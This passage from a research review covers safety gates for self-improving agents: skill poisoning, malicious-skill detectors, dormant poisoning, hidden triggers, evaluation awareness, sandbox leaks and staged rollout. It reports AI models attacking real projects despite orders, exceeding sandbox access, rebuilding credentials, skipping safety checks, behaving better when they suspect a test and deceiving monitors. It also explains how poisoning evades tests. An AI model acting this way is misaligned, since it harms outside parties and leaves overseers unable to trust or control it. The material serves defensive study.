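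| SecureClaw | 7 | 90 | 37 |
| SafeEvolve | 6 | 61 | 13 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 | 78 | 17 |

SecureClaw checks an OpenClaw installation against fixed security rules. ClawKeeper adds safety instructions, plug-ins and a separate program that monitors the agent. The "usefulness records only" system is a control that manages skills at the same points as SafeEvolve but is given no safety information.

SafeEvolve cut the number of harmful tasks from 32 (21.3%) to six (4.0%), a fall too large to be luck. Its lead over SecureClaw is a single task, which could be chance, and so could the gap between six and 12. If two defences allowed harm in 4% and 8% of tasks, researchers would need to test each on about 550 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tasks that share a library are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

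The automated judge adds more uncertainty. In a sample checked by hand, it wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless cases as harmful. At that rate, it would flag about six of 150 tasks even if none were harmful. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower, but a ranking based on one or two tasks is still unreliable.

Results also differed greatly between the two learning methods, which the average doesn't show. With EvoSkill, SafeEvolve reduced harmful tasks from 21 to one, but the control, which did not consider safety, reduced them to zero. With AutoSkill, SafeEvolve reduced them from 11 to five, while there were 12 with the control. The evidence that SafeEvolve's safety checks themselves helped therefore comes mainly from AutoSkill, and it is at most suggestive because the difference is only six or seven tasks out of 75.

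With SafeEvolve, the agents usefully completed substantially fewer new-session tasks, 61 (40.7%) instead of 80 (53.3%). Much of this loss may come from retiring skills. When the team switched off safety-based retirement, useful tasks rose to 91, while harmful ones rose only from six to eight. Many skills combine a useful procedure with one bad step, and retirement removes both.

SafeEvolve-UP is designed to preserve more of a skill's usefulness. It replays a repaired skill on a few ordinary tasks and rejects the repair if the skill has become less useful. The original skill then goes into a reversible quarantine. This version recovered 17 of the 19 useful tasks that SafeEvolve had lost, with two more harmful ones. But its replay checks whether the repair damaged the skill, not whether the skill is dangerous. Neither version runs a new skill in a sandbox to see whether it steals anything.

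Mao and colleagues used that kind of test when they built the benchmark. An automated attacker looked for pairs of tasks, one hostile and one ordinary. It ran the hostile task, had a learning method write a skill from the result, then ran the ordinary task with and without the skill. A pair was a promising attack if the ordinary task was safe without the skill but harmful with it. An operator could use almost the same comparison to decide which skills to accept, but the study used it only to find attacks.

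### Skill-V: re-marking old attempts

Rerunning an agent for every proposed change is slow, so *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a revised skill against records of past attempts instead. Each skill has a checklist of what should happen if the agent follows the skill correctly, such as picking up an object before trying to heat it. The checklist may be too lenient if an attempt satisfies it but fails, or too strict if an attempt succeeds without satisfying it. A language model then proposes a revision.

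The gate applies the old and new checklists to stored attempts and compares how well each predicts success. It rejects the revision if the new checklist makes more mistakes overall, wrongly fails more of the successful attempts, or has lower balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). A checklist can't score well on balanced accuracy just because most of the stored attempts succeeded.

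In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent succeeded 95.3% of the time with this gate and 75.0% without it. It succeeded 73.4% of the time with a library that never changed, so learning without the gate barely helped. The gated system accepted ten revisions, while the ungated system accepted 46, of which 27 would have met all of the gate's conditions.

Some of the 20-point gap probably came from differences between the models rather than the gate's effect on the library, because each version of the system trained its own model alongside its library. When Ma and colleagues removed all the skills from the model trained with the gate, it still succeeded 78.6% of the time, more often than the ungated system did with its skills.

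The gate covers only revisions. New skills go live immediately, before they have a checklist, so a poisoned skill could do harm without being tested. Nobody attacked Skill-V in these experiments, and the simulator decided whether each attempt had succeeded. If users' votes decided this instead, an attacker could supply both the attempt and the verdict, and the gate would use both as evidence.

*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits when an agent may use a skill. The agent learns from failures and signs of danger as well as successes, and attaches conditions to its skills, such as checking that the user has agreed before submitting data. In tests on business websites, one of its 46 learned skills broke the safety rules, compared with 17 of 39 for one rival method and 12 of 16 for another. The researchers judged this by reviewing the skills against rules they had also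 given to the learning methods. They acknowledge that the conditions can still miss kinds of danger the agent never met while learning.

### Can a detector recognise a malicious skill by reading it?

Review by a model is cheap, so both Verifier-as-Gatekeeper and SafeEvolve use it. Larger tests of programs that detect malicious skills suggest that operators should not depend on such review. Agents did not learn the malicious skills in these tests from users, and researchers created most of them, but an unsafe instruction looks much the same whatever its source.

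Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious skills automatically and kept a generated skill only if they saw it misbehave in a sandbox. The strongest tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of those with malicious code but did far worse on those that hid the attack in ordinary instructions. A poisoned skill may well belong to this harder group, since an instruction like "back up the configuration to the team server" could appear in many honest projects.

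Some tools other researchers had built for related problems flagged far too many harmless skills, up to 3,979 of the 4,000. Results also depended heavily on which malicious skills the team used. Most of the 703 they found in circulation came from a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency, and two accounts had published 81% of them. The virus-scanning service VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when the team counted only these 703 skills.

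Generated skills had to misbehave in a sandbox to be included in the collection. This makes their labels trustworthy, but it also makes the collection less useful for judging a sandbox gate, because a skill that behaved well in the sandbox and badly elsewhere would have been excluded.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined skills from 13 public sources into *MaliciousSkillBench*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, and tested whether detectors worked on sources they had not been trained on. On those unseen sources, the strongest detector the researchers trained caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones.

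Suppose 100 of 10,000 new skills are malicious. This detector would catch about 96 of them but also flag about 6,180 harmless ones, so only about one in 65 flagged skills would be malicious. Rejecting every flagged skill would discard most of what the agent had learned, and checking them all by hand would take a lot of reviewers. The off-the-shelf scanners that raised few false alarms missed most of the attacks.

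Scanners can perform much better in their developers' own tests. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner caught 250 of 270 malicious skills without flagging any of 270 harmless ones. But the researchers had generated the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, whereas real skills often read passwords or contact servers for good reasons. Simple pattern matching accounted for all 250 detections. *SkillsMetric* (2026) found that scanners that only inspect a skill's text and code got weak signals, or none, from attacks that worked through the meaning of the instructions.

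Some of the most direct support for testing skills by running them comes from *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes a detector that combines a scan of the skill, a sandbox run and a language model's judgement. Evidence from the sandbox improved detection more than the scan did. Adding the scan to the sandbox evidence caught five more malicious skills, with no additional false alarms. However, the researchers ran each skill only once, and they warn that a clean result does not prove a skill harmless, because the run may never trigger the harmful step.

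Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Defense-as-Skill* that checks before installation are necessary but not enough. They built a guard that tells the agent to compare each sensitive action with the user's request, then continue, choose another approach or ask for confirmation. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48.2% to 10.4%, and from 60.6% to 11.5% for kinds of attack that the team had not used to develop it. Because the guard is itself a set of instructions, it works only if the agent consults it.

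### What about lessons in the model's weights?

The experiments above mostly test skills stored as text. There is less evidence about gates for weight updates, but two cases give reason for caution. GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed OpenAI's pre-release checks, and the poisoned model in *LLM Hypnosis* kept its scores on a general benchmark.

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a method, Lookahead Defense, that comes fairly close to a gate for poisoned updates. It first records the released model's responses to harmful requests, which are usually refusals. It then checks whether a proposed update would make those responses less likely, and whether it would make the same refusals more likely for ordinary requests. The second check is included because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look very safe.

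Lookahead Defense always compares the model with the released version, not with the previous training step. This should help it detect gradual damage, as a drift limit would. But it focuses on behaviour that the original model would have refused. The model in *LLM Hypnosis* wrote insecure code in response to normal programming requests, so the update could leave every saved refusal intact.

*PoTS* (2025) checks an update against the checkpoint immediately before it. An auditor retrains the model's final layers on the same data, in the same order, and looks for signs that the developer has planted a hidden behaviour. The method could suit online learning because the auditor can check a random sample of updates instead of all of them. But it is designed to catch a dishonest developer. If users had poisoned the data, the retrained layers would probably learn the same hidden behaviour, and the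 auditor would see nothing wrong. The experiments also used small models, and the method fits poorly with LoRA, a common way of training a small add-on instead of the whole model.

Neither method tests what a model does with tools after learning from users' votes.

### Which parts of the proposal have researchers tested?

These studies test parts of the full proposal separately.

| Part of the proposal | Closest evidence | What is still missing |
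|---|---|---|
| Hold back new lessons until they pass | Shang and colleagues: better performance over five rounds | Hostile users, and a measure of harm |
| Run the agent with and without the lesson | Shang and colleagues used this to compare success, and Mao and colleagues to find attacks | A gate that uses the comparison to reject harmful lessons |
| Test lessons together | Shang and colleagues: joint selection added eight points | Lessons that an attacker designed to combine |
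| Stop lessons from hostile tasks | Mao and colleagues: much less harm, mainly from reading skills and tracking their use | Sandbox runs that look for harm before first use |
| Gate updates to the weights | Lookahead Defense: compares proposed updates with the released model's refusals | Poisoning through votes, and tests with tools |
| Grant tool access in stages | None of these experiments | A comparison with granting full access at once |

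Researchers could fill the largest gap by combining the hostile episodes from *Practice Makes Unsafe* with Verifier-as-Gatekeeper's method of keeping each new skill hidden. They would run the agent on ordinary tasks with and without the skill, and reject the skill if the agent did something harmful. They could then use the new-session tasks to measure how much harm still got through and how many useful skills the gate wrongly rejected. The attackers in the experiment would also need to know how the gate works, since a real attacker could learn this by watching which skills it accepts.

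## Why might a harmful behaviour pass the sandbox test?

A pass means only that the operator saw no harm in the runs it made. Harmful behaviour can still be present if it is too rare for those runs to show, if it depends on a trigger or on later training, or if the model behaves better because it has recognised the test. The sandbox can also fail as a barrier, in which case the test itself can cause harm. (Skills that do harm only in combination can slip through too, as can poison aimed at a subject nobody thought to check.)

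### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an agent does harm in a fraction p of its tasks. If the operator runs n independent tests, the chance that none of them shows any harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 4.9%. After 300 clean runs, the operator can say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but it could be just under that. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day does harm 1,000 times a day. As a rule of thumb, after n clean tests the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

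| How often harm occurs | Chance that 300 tests show it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

Even 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one input in a million.

A harmful behaviour might pass the sandbox test because it is too rare to appear in the number of runs tested. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so once. If Mythos 5.1's true rate is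 one in 300, a test of only 100 runs would have a 72% chance of missing the behaviour.

The 300 runs also provide less evidence than 300 independent tests would, because they were three attempts at each of the 100 scenarios. If a model's conduct depended entirely on the scenario, the operator would have only 100 independent tests, and the limit on the failure rate would rise to about 3%. In either case, the limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, so clean results from setting up projects are weak evidence of how an agent handles email.

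A model can behave safely in a single run by chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes an internal research model that was attacking outside systems and stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from the same point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the runs.

When only a limited number of tests can be run, the best response is to choose them deliberately. If a hostile tester can find situations in which the agent does harm one time in ten, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic automates this search with an auditor, a second model that invents the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In 150 runs of a hacking exercise that was impossible to complete, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31%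 for Opus 5.

These percentages don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that they are probably inflated because the auditor is looking for trouble, and says it doesn't know how often such situations arise in practice. Anthropic's alignment researchers also say that a failure found by targeted auditing matters for real use only if a similar situation could plausibly occur there and the model behaves the same way outside an audit.

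A harmful behaviour can also pass because nobody thought to test the situation in which it appears. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal behaviour as severe as it later found, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. It has since added one. AISI has released a free tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This saves computation, but the tool only runs tests that someone has already written.

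### Triggers that the tests don't contain

The best-known demonstration of a hidden trigger in a language model is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used the current date in 2023 would have seen only safe code. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training the models against misbehaviour that testers had provoked could even backfire by teaching them to recognise the trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, with full control of the training, so the experiment did not test whether a user could plant it.

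A trigger can be an ordinary word, topic or style of writing, not just a date or a strange string of letters. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes one model triggered by the word "pls", one by any reference to Joe Biden and one by Gen-Z slang. Random tests are more likely to include slang than a secret password, but the tester still has to notice that the failures all involve slang.

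A harmful behaviour may almost never appear in a sandbox test that doesn't include its trigger. Hu and colleagues planted a harmful output in models during pretraining. In one set of tests, their largest model produced it in up to 16% of samples when the trigger was present. When the trigger was absent, none of the models produced it in more than 0.06% of samples after later training, and some never did. At a rate of 0.06%, 300 tests would have about a one in six chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

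A trigger phrase that is rare in ordinary requests may not be rare in practice, because the attacker can supply it. If the agent reads email, for example, the attacker can send it a message containing the phrase.

For this reason, an operator should take test phrases from the training data as well as from ordinary use. It could look for words that turn up unusually often in the feedback from a few accounts, then give the updated agent tasks that contain them. This takes little work, but somebody who has only the finished model can't do it. It would work better if the behaviour is triggered by an odd phrase than by a topic or a style of writing, because honest users write about the same topics and in the same styles.

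*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger, through internal mechanisms that different hidden behaviours share. The method could leave behaviour learned from votes in place if that behaviour uses other mechanisms.

### Poison that appears after more training

In dormant poisoning, an attacker alters a model so that it behaves well when released but becomes harmful after someone trains it further on harmless data. Because further training, rather than a trigger in the input, activates the harmful behaviour, testers find little wrong with the released model however many prompts they try.

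The attacker does this by simulating the future training in advance. In simplified form, the attacker adjusts the weights θ to make this total as small as possible:

λ₁ · S(θ) + λ₂ · H(θ after simulated training) + λ₃ · H(θ + random noise).

S is small when the model behaves safely, and H is small when it does the harmful thing the attacker wants. The first term therefore keeps the released model safe, while the second makes it harmful after a few steps of practice training. The attacker doesn't know exactly what data the next person will train on, so the third term makes the result less sensitive to the details of that training. The three λs set how much each term counts.

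*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, released in October 2026, extends this attack from text answers to actions. One small agent was poisoned with three kinds of harmful behaviour at once (cybercrime, disinformation and fraud). On test cases similar to those used in the poisoning, it took the harmful action 1.0% of the time before further training and 98.7% of the time after training on ordinary examples of software tool use.

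The same work proposes Lookahead Defense, which checks each training step against the released model's original responses. It estimates where the next step would take the model, and adds a penalty only if that step would weaken a saved safe response or make the model refuse harmless requests. The table shows how often four poisoned agents took harmful actions, averaged over two sets of tests.

| Agent | At release | After ordinary training | After training with Lookahead Defense |
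|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.0% | 93.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 13.2% | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reads screens | 23.3% | 80.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads screens | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.0% |

The defence achieved these large reductions with only 50 saved examples. An older method called Lisa left the Granite agent with a slightly lower rate of harmful actions (10.0%) than this defence did, but it also made the agent worse at its ordinary work, with a score of 62.5% against 75.9%.

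Looking ahead matters mostly because it avoids needless refusals. When the researchers only mixed the saved examples into the training of a poisoned chatbot, harmful answers fell to zero, but the chatbot refused 44% of harmless requests in a test of over-caution. With the full method, it refused 2%. The method also worked on models that carried a *Sleeper Agents* trigger. After ordinary training, between 63.5% and 74.5% of their answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with at most 6% with the method.

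In the experiment most relevant to a system that learns online, one poisoned chatbot was trained three times in a row, on mathematics, then medical questions, then code. Without a defence, its rate of harmful answers was 61.5% after the first round and 73% after the third. With Lookahead Defense, the rate never exceeded 1.5%. A system such as Cursor's would go through far more than three updates in a week.

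The attacker has to edit the model's weights before release, so an ordinary user can't carry out this attack by voting. The danger is to an operator who downloads someone else's model and trains it on users' feedback, because honest feedback could activate the harmful behaviour. Even an unpoisoned version of the chatbot went from 0.5% to 9.5% harmful answers after the mathematics training.

Repeating the tests after every update would give the operator a chance to catch dormant poison soon after it becomes active, provided the tests cover the harmful behaviour. The main drawback is the computation required. With a new checkpoint every five hours, 300 runs per checkpoint would come to about 1,440 runs a day. Lowering the limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that to about 14,400.

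An attacker can also keep trying until a poisoned update passes. Suppose the sandbox test catches 90% of poisoned updates. If an attacker poisons ten updates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The operator can reduce this risk by investigating the accounts behind a failed update instead of just discarding the checkpoint.

### A model that recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues built their 100 exercises after a real incident. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to break into a practice network. The model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project run by someone outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the project's maintainer refused the code. AISI summarised its inquiry in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that October.

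In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's newer models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the newer models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as their developer intends. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

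The two changes are hard to separate. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, k its rate of harmful behaviour when it does, and u the rate when it doesn't. The tester observes

a × k + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attacks in 60% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the tester sees attacks in 59% of them overall. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test in 99% of runs, the tester sees attacks in only 0.6%, although the successor is just as dangerous when it believes the situation is real. A successor that had become less dangerous could also produce the 0.6% result, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

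Other research also suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models which say they are being tested often behave more safely, but this is a correlation, and cautious models might just be more suspicious. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, and this changed how often it acted covertly. In a third study, from 2025, the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models, so an operator can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

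Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks its environment is fake may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's exercises, but in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. It could do this less often in real work. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had written that the environment was simulated.

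Statements like these are poor evidence that a model would behave well in reality. In the July incident, Mythos 5 called a real person a simulated "persona". Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the incident with up to 16 added facts showing that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually agreed when asked that an attack would hurt someone, but it kept attacking in every replay. When they also added an explicit order not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays. An operator who only asked the updated agent about its likely behaviour would get a much better impression of it than one who watched it act.

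The same excuses can mislead the system that grades the test. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reads records of other models' work, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in an earlier incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was hidden. A grader in a sandbox would be even easier to persuade because the excuse is true there. But hiding the reasoning can also remove evidence of bad intentions that the finished work conceals. In AISI's tests of research sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview sometimes continued sabotage begun earlier in the record. In 65% of those cases, its reasoning did not match what it presented to the user. An operator could have one grader judge the actions alone and another look for mismatches between the actions and the reasoning.

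A clean result can also mean that the model tried and failed. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in AISI's exercises, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm to outsiders, so it might do more where the obstacles are smaller. AISI has also raised the possibility that sophisticated models sabotage work only when confident of succeeding.

Training a model on user feedback may also make it better at recognising the sandbox. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), training a model to be more sycophantic made it more aware of being tested. User votes that reward flattery, like those behind GPT-4o's April 2025 update, might have the same effect, though nobody appears to have checked this.

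### Making the test more like real use

Sandboxes often contain clues that they are tests. When AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Invented customers and fake passwords may also look artificial to a capable model.

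Replaying real traffic helps with this. The operator takes records of actual tasks, cuts each one off at a chosen point and lets the updated model continue from there, with imitation tools in place of the real ones. The tasks are then as messy as real work and occur in realistic proportions. Real traffic also provides a baseline for how often a model suspects it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found its models raised this idea in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If a model does so in half of an operator's sandbox runs, the operator has good reason to doubt that the results will carry over to real use.

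Replays can reveal large differences between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the July incident, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But the result can depend heavily on which record the operator chooses. Opus 5 held back every time in replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to a different attack, but almost never held back in a replay of the internal research model's incident.

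Anthropic cautions that such replays don't reliably show how often a newer model would cause trouble on its own. The newer model inherits a history that another model wrote, and might never have got into that position itself. Replays also use private conversations, which may contain passwords or medical details, and someone has to invent the response whenever the updated model does something the old one didn't. Because replays contain only past traffic, they won't include a trigger that an attacker is saving for later.

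### Looking inside the model

Many models that suspect a test don't mention it, which makes it harder for testers to allow for recognition. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.5% to 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% to 17.1%. Yet when the testers asked directly, both models could tell these tests from real use. Anthropic also acknowledges, in its assessment of Mythos 5, that the model's awareness of evaluations is "not always verbalized".

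Researchers therefore look for signs that the model recognises a test in its activations, the internal numbers it calculates while producing an answer. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, Mythos Preview's activations suggested that it was privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. An operator could use such a signal to set aside runs in which the model seemed suspicious, or could compare the signal before and after each update. If the signal jumped after a day of learning from users, a better score on the safety tests would deserve less trust.

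These readings are still rough. Anthropic says its internal evidence about the Mythos 5 incident only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. The signals may also not mean what their labels imply. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that artificially strengthening patterns linked with sycophancy in one model raised its awareness of being tested about as much as strengthening patterns linked with scheming.

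*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a model trained to leave a marker when it recognises an evaluation, even if it doesn't mention the evaluation. Researchers can then check a detector of this recognition against the marker, answer by answer. The trained model may not represent recognition in the same way as an ordinary one, so a detector that works on it could still fail on others.

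Checking a model's internals takes specialists and access to the weights, which an operator who rents a model from another company usually lacks. Comparing the internals before and after an update also has the same weakness as a drift limit, because the largest changes may not be the harmful ones. Until researchers can reliably tell which changes matter, an unusual reading is better used as a reason to run more tests than to pass or fail an update.

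### A sandbox connected to the internet

All of these tests rely on the agent's actions not reaching anyone. In 2026 that safeguard failed several times. Anthropic disclosed in July that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which a model gained access to the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth, from January. In each case, Claude was told that it was in an exercise with no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open through a misconfiguration.

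Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with almost the same name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's models also got internet access through a misconfiguration at the same testing company.

AISI's July incident was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, as its *Incident Report* explains. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction. AISI's incident calls for more care in deciding what a test should be allowed to access, while the other case calls for better checks on isolation.

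This kind of leak is particularly bad for a gate, which is meant to let a possibly poisoned agent misbehave safely. Telling the agent that nothing is real may also remove one of its reasons to hold back. When Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's attack with extra evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it about two-thirds of the time, much as before. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Instructions can therefore help, but a poisoned model might ignore them, and Mythos 5 sometimes did in AISI's replays.

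Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. Fixing the isolation is mostly ordinary security engineering. The operator can block connections with controls the agent can't change, keep real passwords out of the sandbox, and confirm before every batch of tests that a harmless attempt to reach an outside server fails. This last check takes seconds and would be worth repeating during the batch, since settings can change. AISI describes a model that was trying to cheat on a test and attempted to get into the institute's testing systems from outside. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

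Searching the records afterwards is slower and less certain. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and staff found it only in August, while gathering records for an outside investigator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. If the sandbox test runs every few hours, an open connection discovered seven months later would have affected more than a thousand rounds.

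## If a harmful lesson gets through, what limits the damage?

Even if the skill that installs the key-stealing Git hook passes every test and reaches programmers' computers, the hook still has to find keys and send them somewhere. The operator can therefore limit the damage by restricting what the agent can reach. The operator can also release the new version to a few users first, and go back to an older version if somebody notices the theft.

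### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) calls the most damage an agent could do its "blast radius". Anthropic first relied on users to limit it, by having Claude Code ask permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. A programmer who has clicked "allow" forty times in a morning would probably also allow a hook that backs up some settings.

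Anthropic then added a sandbox where the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder, but has no network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. The key-stealing hook could not upload anything from inside such a sandbox, but it could still work outside one.

Hard limits matter most when the model has no sign that an action is harmful. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, safeguards that check whether an action matches the user's wishes had no basis for blocking it. A learned habit of backing up settings could pass those checks in much the same way. Blocking the outside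 address would have stopped the theft even when Claude followed the instruction.

These limits can have flaws. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The file contained the attacker's access key and instructions to use it, and the upload went through because Anthropic's address was approved. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the virtual machine's own key. In another flaw, Claude Code ran hooks (commands that run automatically) from a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust the folder.

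Microsoft describes similar problems with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub login expired. It read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it and saved the new credentials for later. Microsoft now keeps the software that governs the agent on a separate machine from the code the agent writes. Programs on the agent's machine receive a placeholder that would be useless to a thief. A proxy outside that machine replaces it with the real credential for a single request to a single approved destination. Passwords written in a customer's own files are still exposed, and Microsoft is still piloting a filter to remove them before the model reads them.

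Microsoft also warns that one user can teach a shared agent to behave in ways that later affect people with more authority. It therefore limits which tools the agent can use, and which memories it can read or change, based on the current user's role. Ordinary users can chat with the agent but can't change what it does for everyone else.

### Why not restrict everything?

Access limits can't prevent harm that the agent has permission to cause. Microsoft had told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. Nobody had attacked it, but a false memory planted by an attacker could have the same effect.

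The agent can now read data on its own, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. This is safe, but Microsoft points out that if every meaningful action needs approval, people are still running the system step by step. It is building a separate guard that would allow low-risk changes based on the action, its target and the evidence behind it. Claude Code already has an automatic mode that uses a classifier to approve commands. The classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps, so Anthropic treats it as an addition to the sandbox rather than a replacement.

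Tight confinement has other drawbacks. When Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, it can do little damage but can't work with the files on a user's computer. Cowork's virtual machine also blocked the security software that companies use to watch for intruders, so their staff couldn't see what the agent was doing inside.

### Releasing an update to 1% of users

Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day, and an update makes it do something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. If everyone gets the update, about 100 tasks go wrong on the first day. If only a random 1% of users get it, they account for about 10,000 tasks that day, and about one goes wrong.

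A trial that small may not reveal the fault. The chance that nothing goes wrong all day is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

| Who gets the update | For how long | Expected harmful cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 day | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1% of users | 1 day | 1 | 63% |
| 1% of users | 5 hours | 0.2 | 19% |
| 1% of users | 3 days | 3 | 95% |
| 15% of users | 5 hours | 3 | 96% |

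The operator also has to notice the harm. If it notices one harmful case in ten, an average of ten will occur before it notices one, whether the update has gone to 1% of users or to all of them. Ten cases take about ten days to occur in the small trial and less than two and a half hours under full release. If stopping the update then takes another day, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did, full release causes another 100 harmful cases and the small trial causes one more.

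A small trial therefore mainly gives the operator time to react. But few operators would run a trial for ten days. After one day, an operator that notices one case in ten has only about a 10% chance of having noticed any, and it would then probably release the update to everyone.

Rapid updates make it harder to limit the damage by trying each version on a few users first. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, 14 more checkpoints would be ready before a three-day trial on 1% of users ended. If the operator tried each of those on a separate 1%, about 15% of users would have a version still on trial. The later checkpoints would also build on the first, so if the first one failed, the operator might have to discard them all. Giving each update to 15% of users for five hours would produce about as much evidence as the three-day trial, but the next update would be ready before anyone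 had investigated the first complaint.

These figures assume that harm is spread evenly. A random 1% of users might include no customers of the company an attacker is targeting, and the attacker can wait for the full release before using a trigger.

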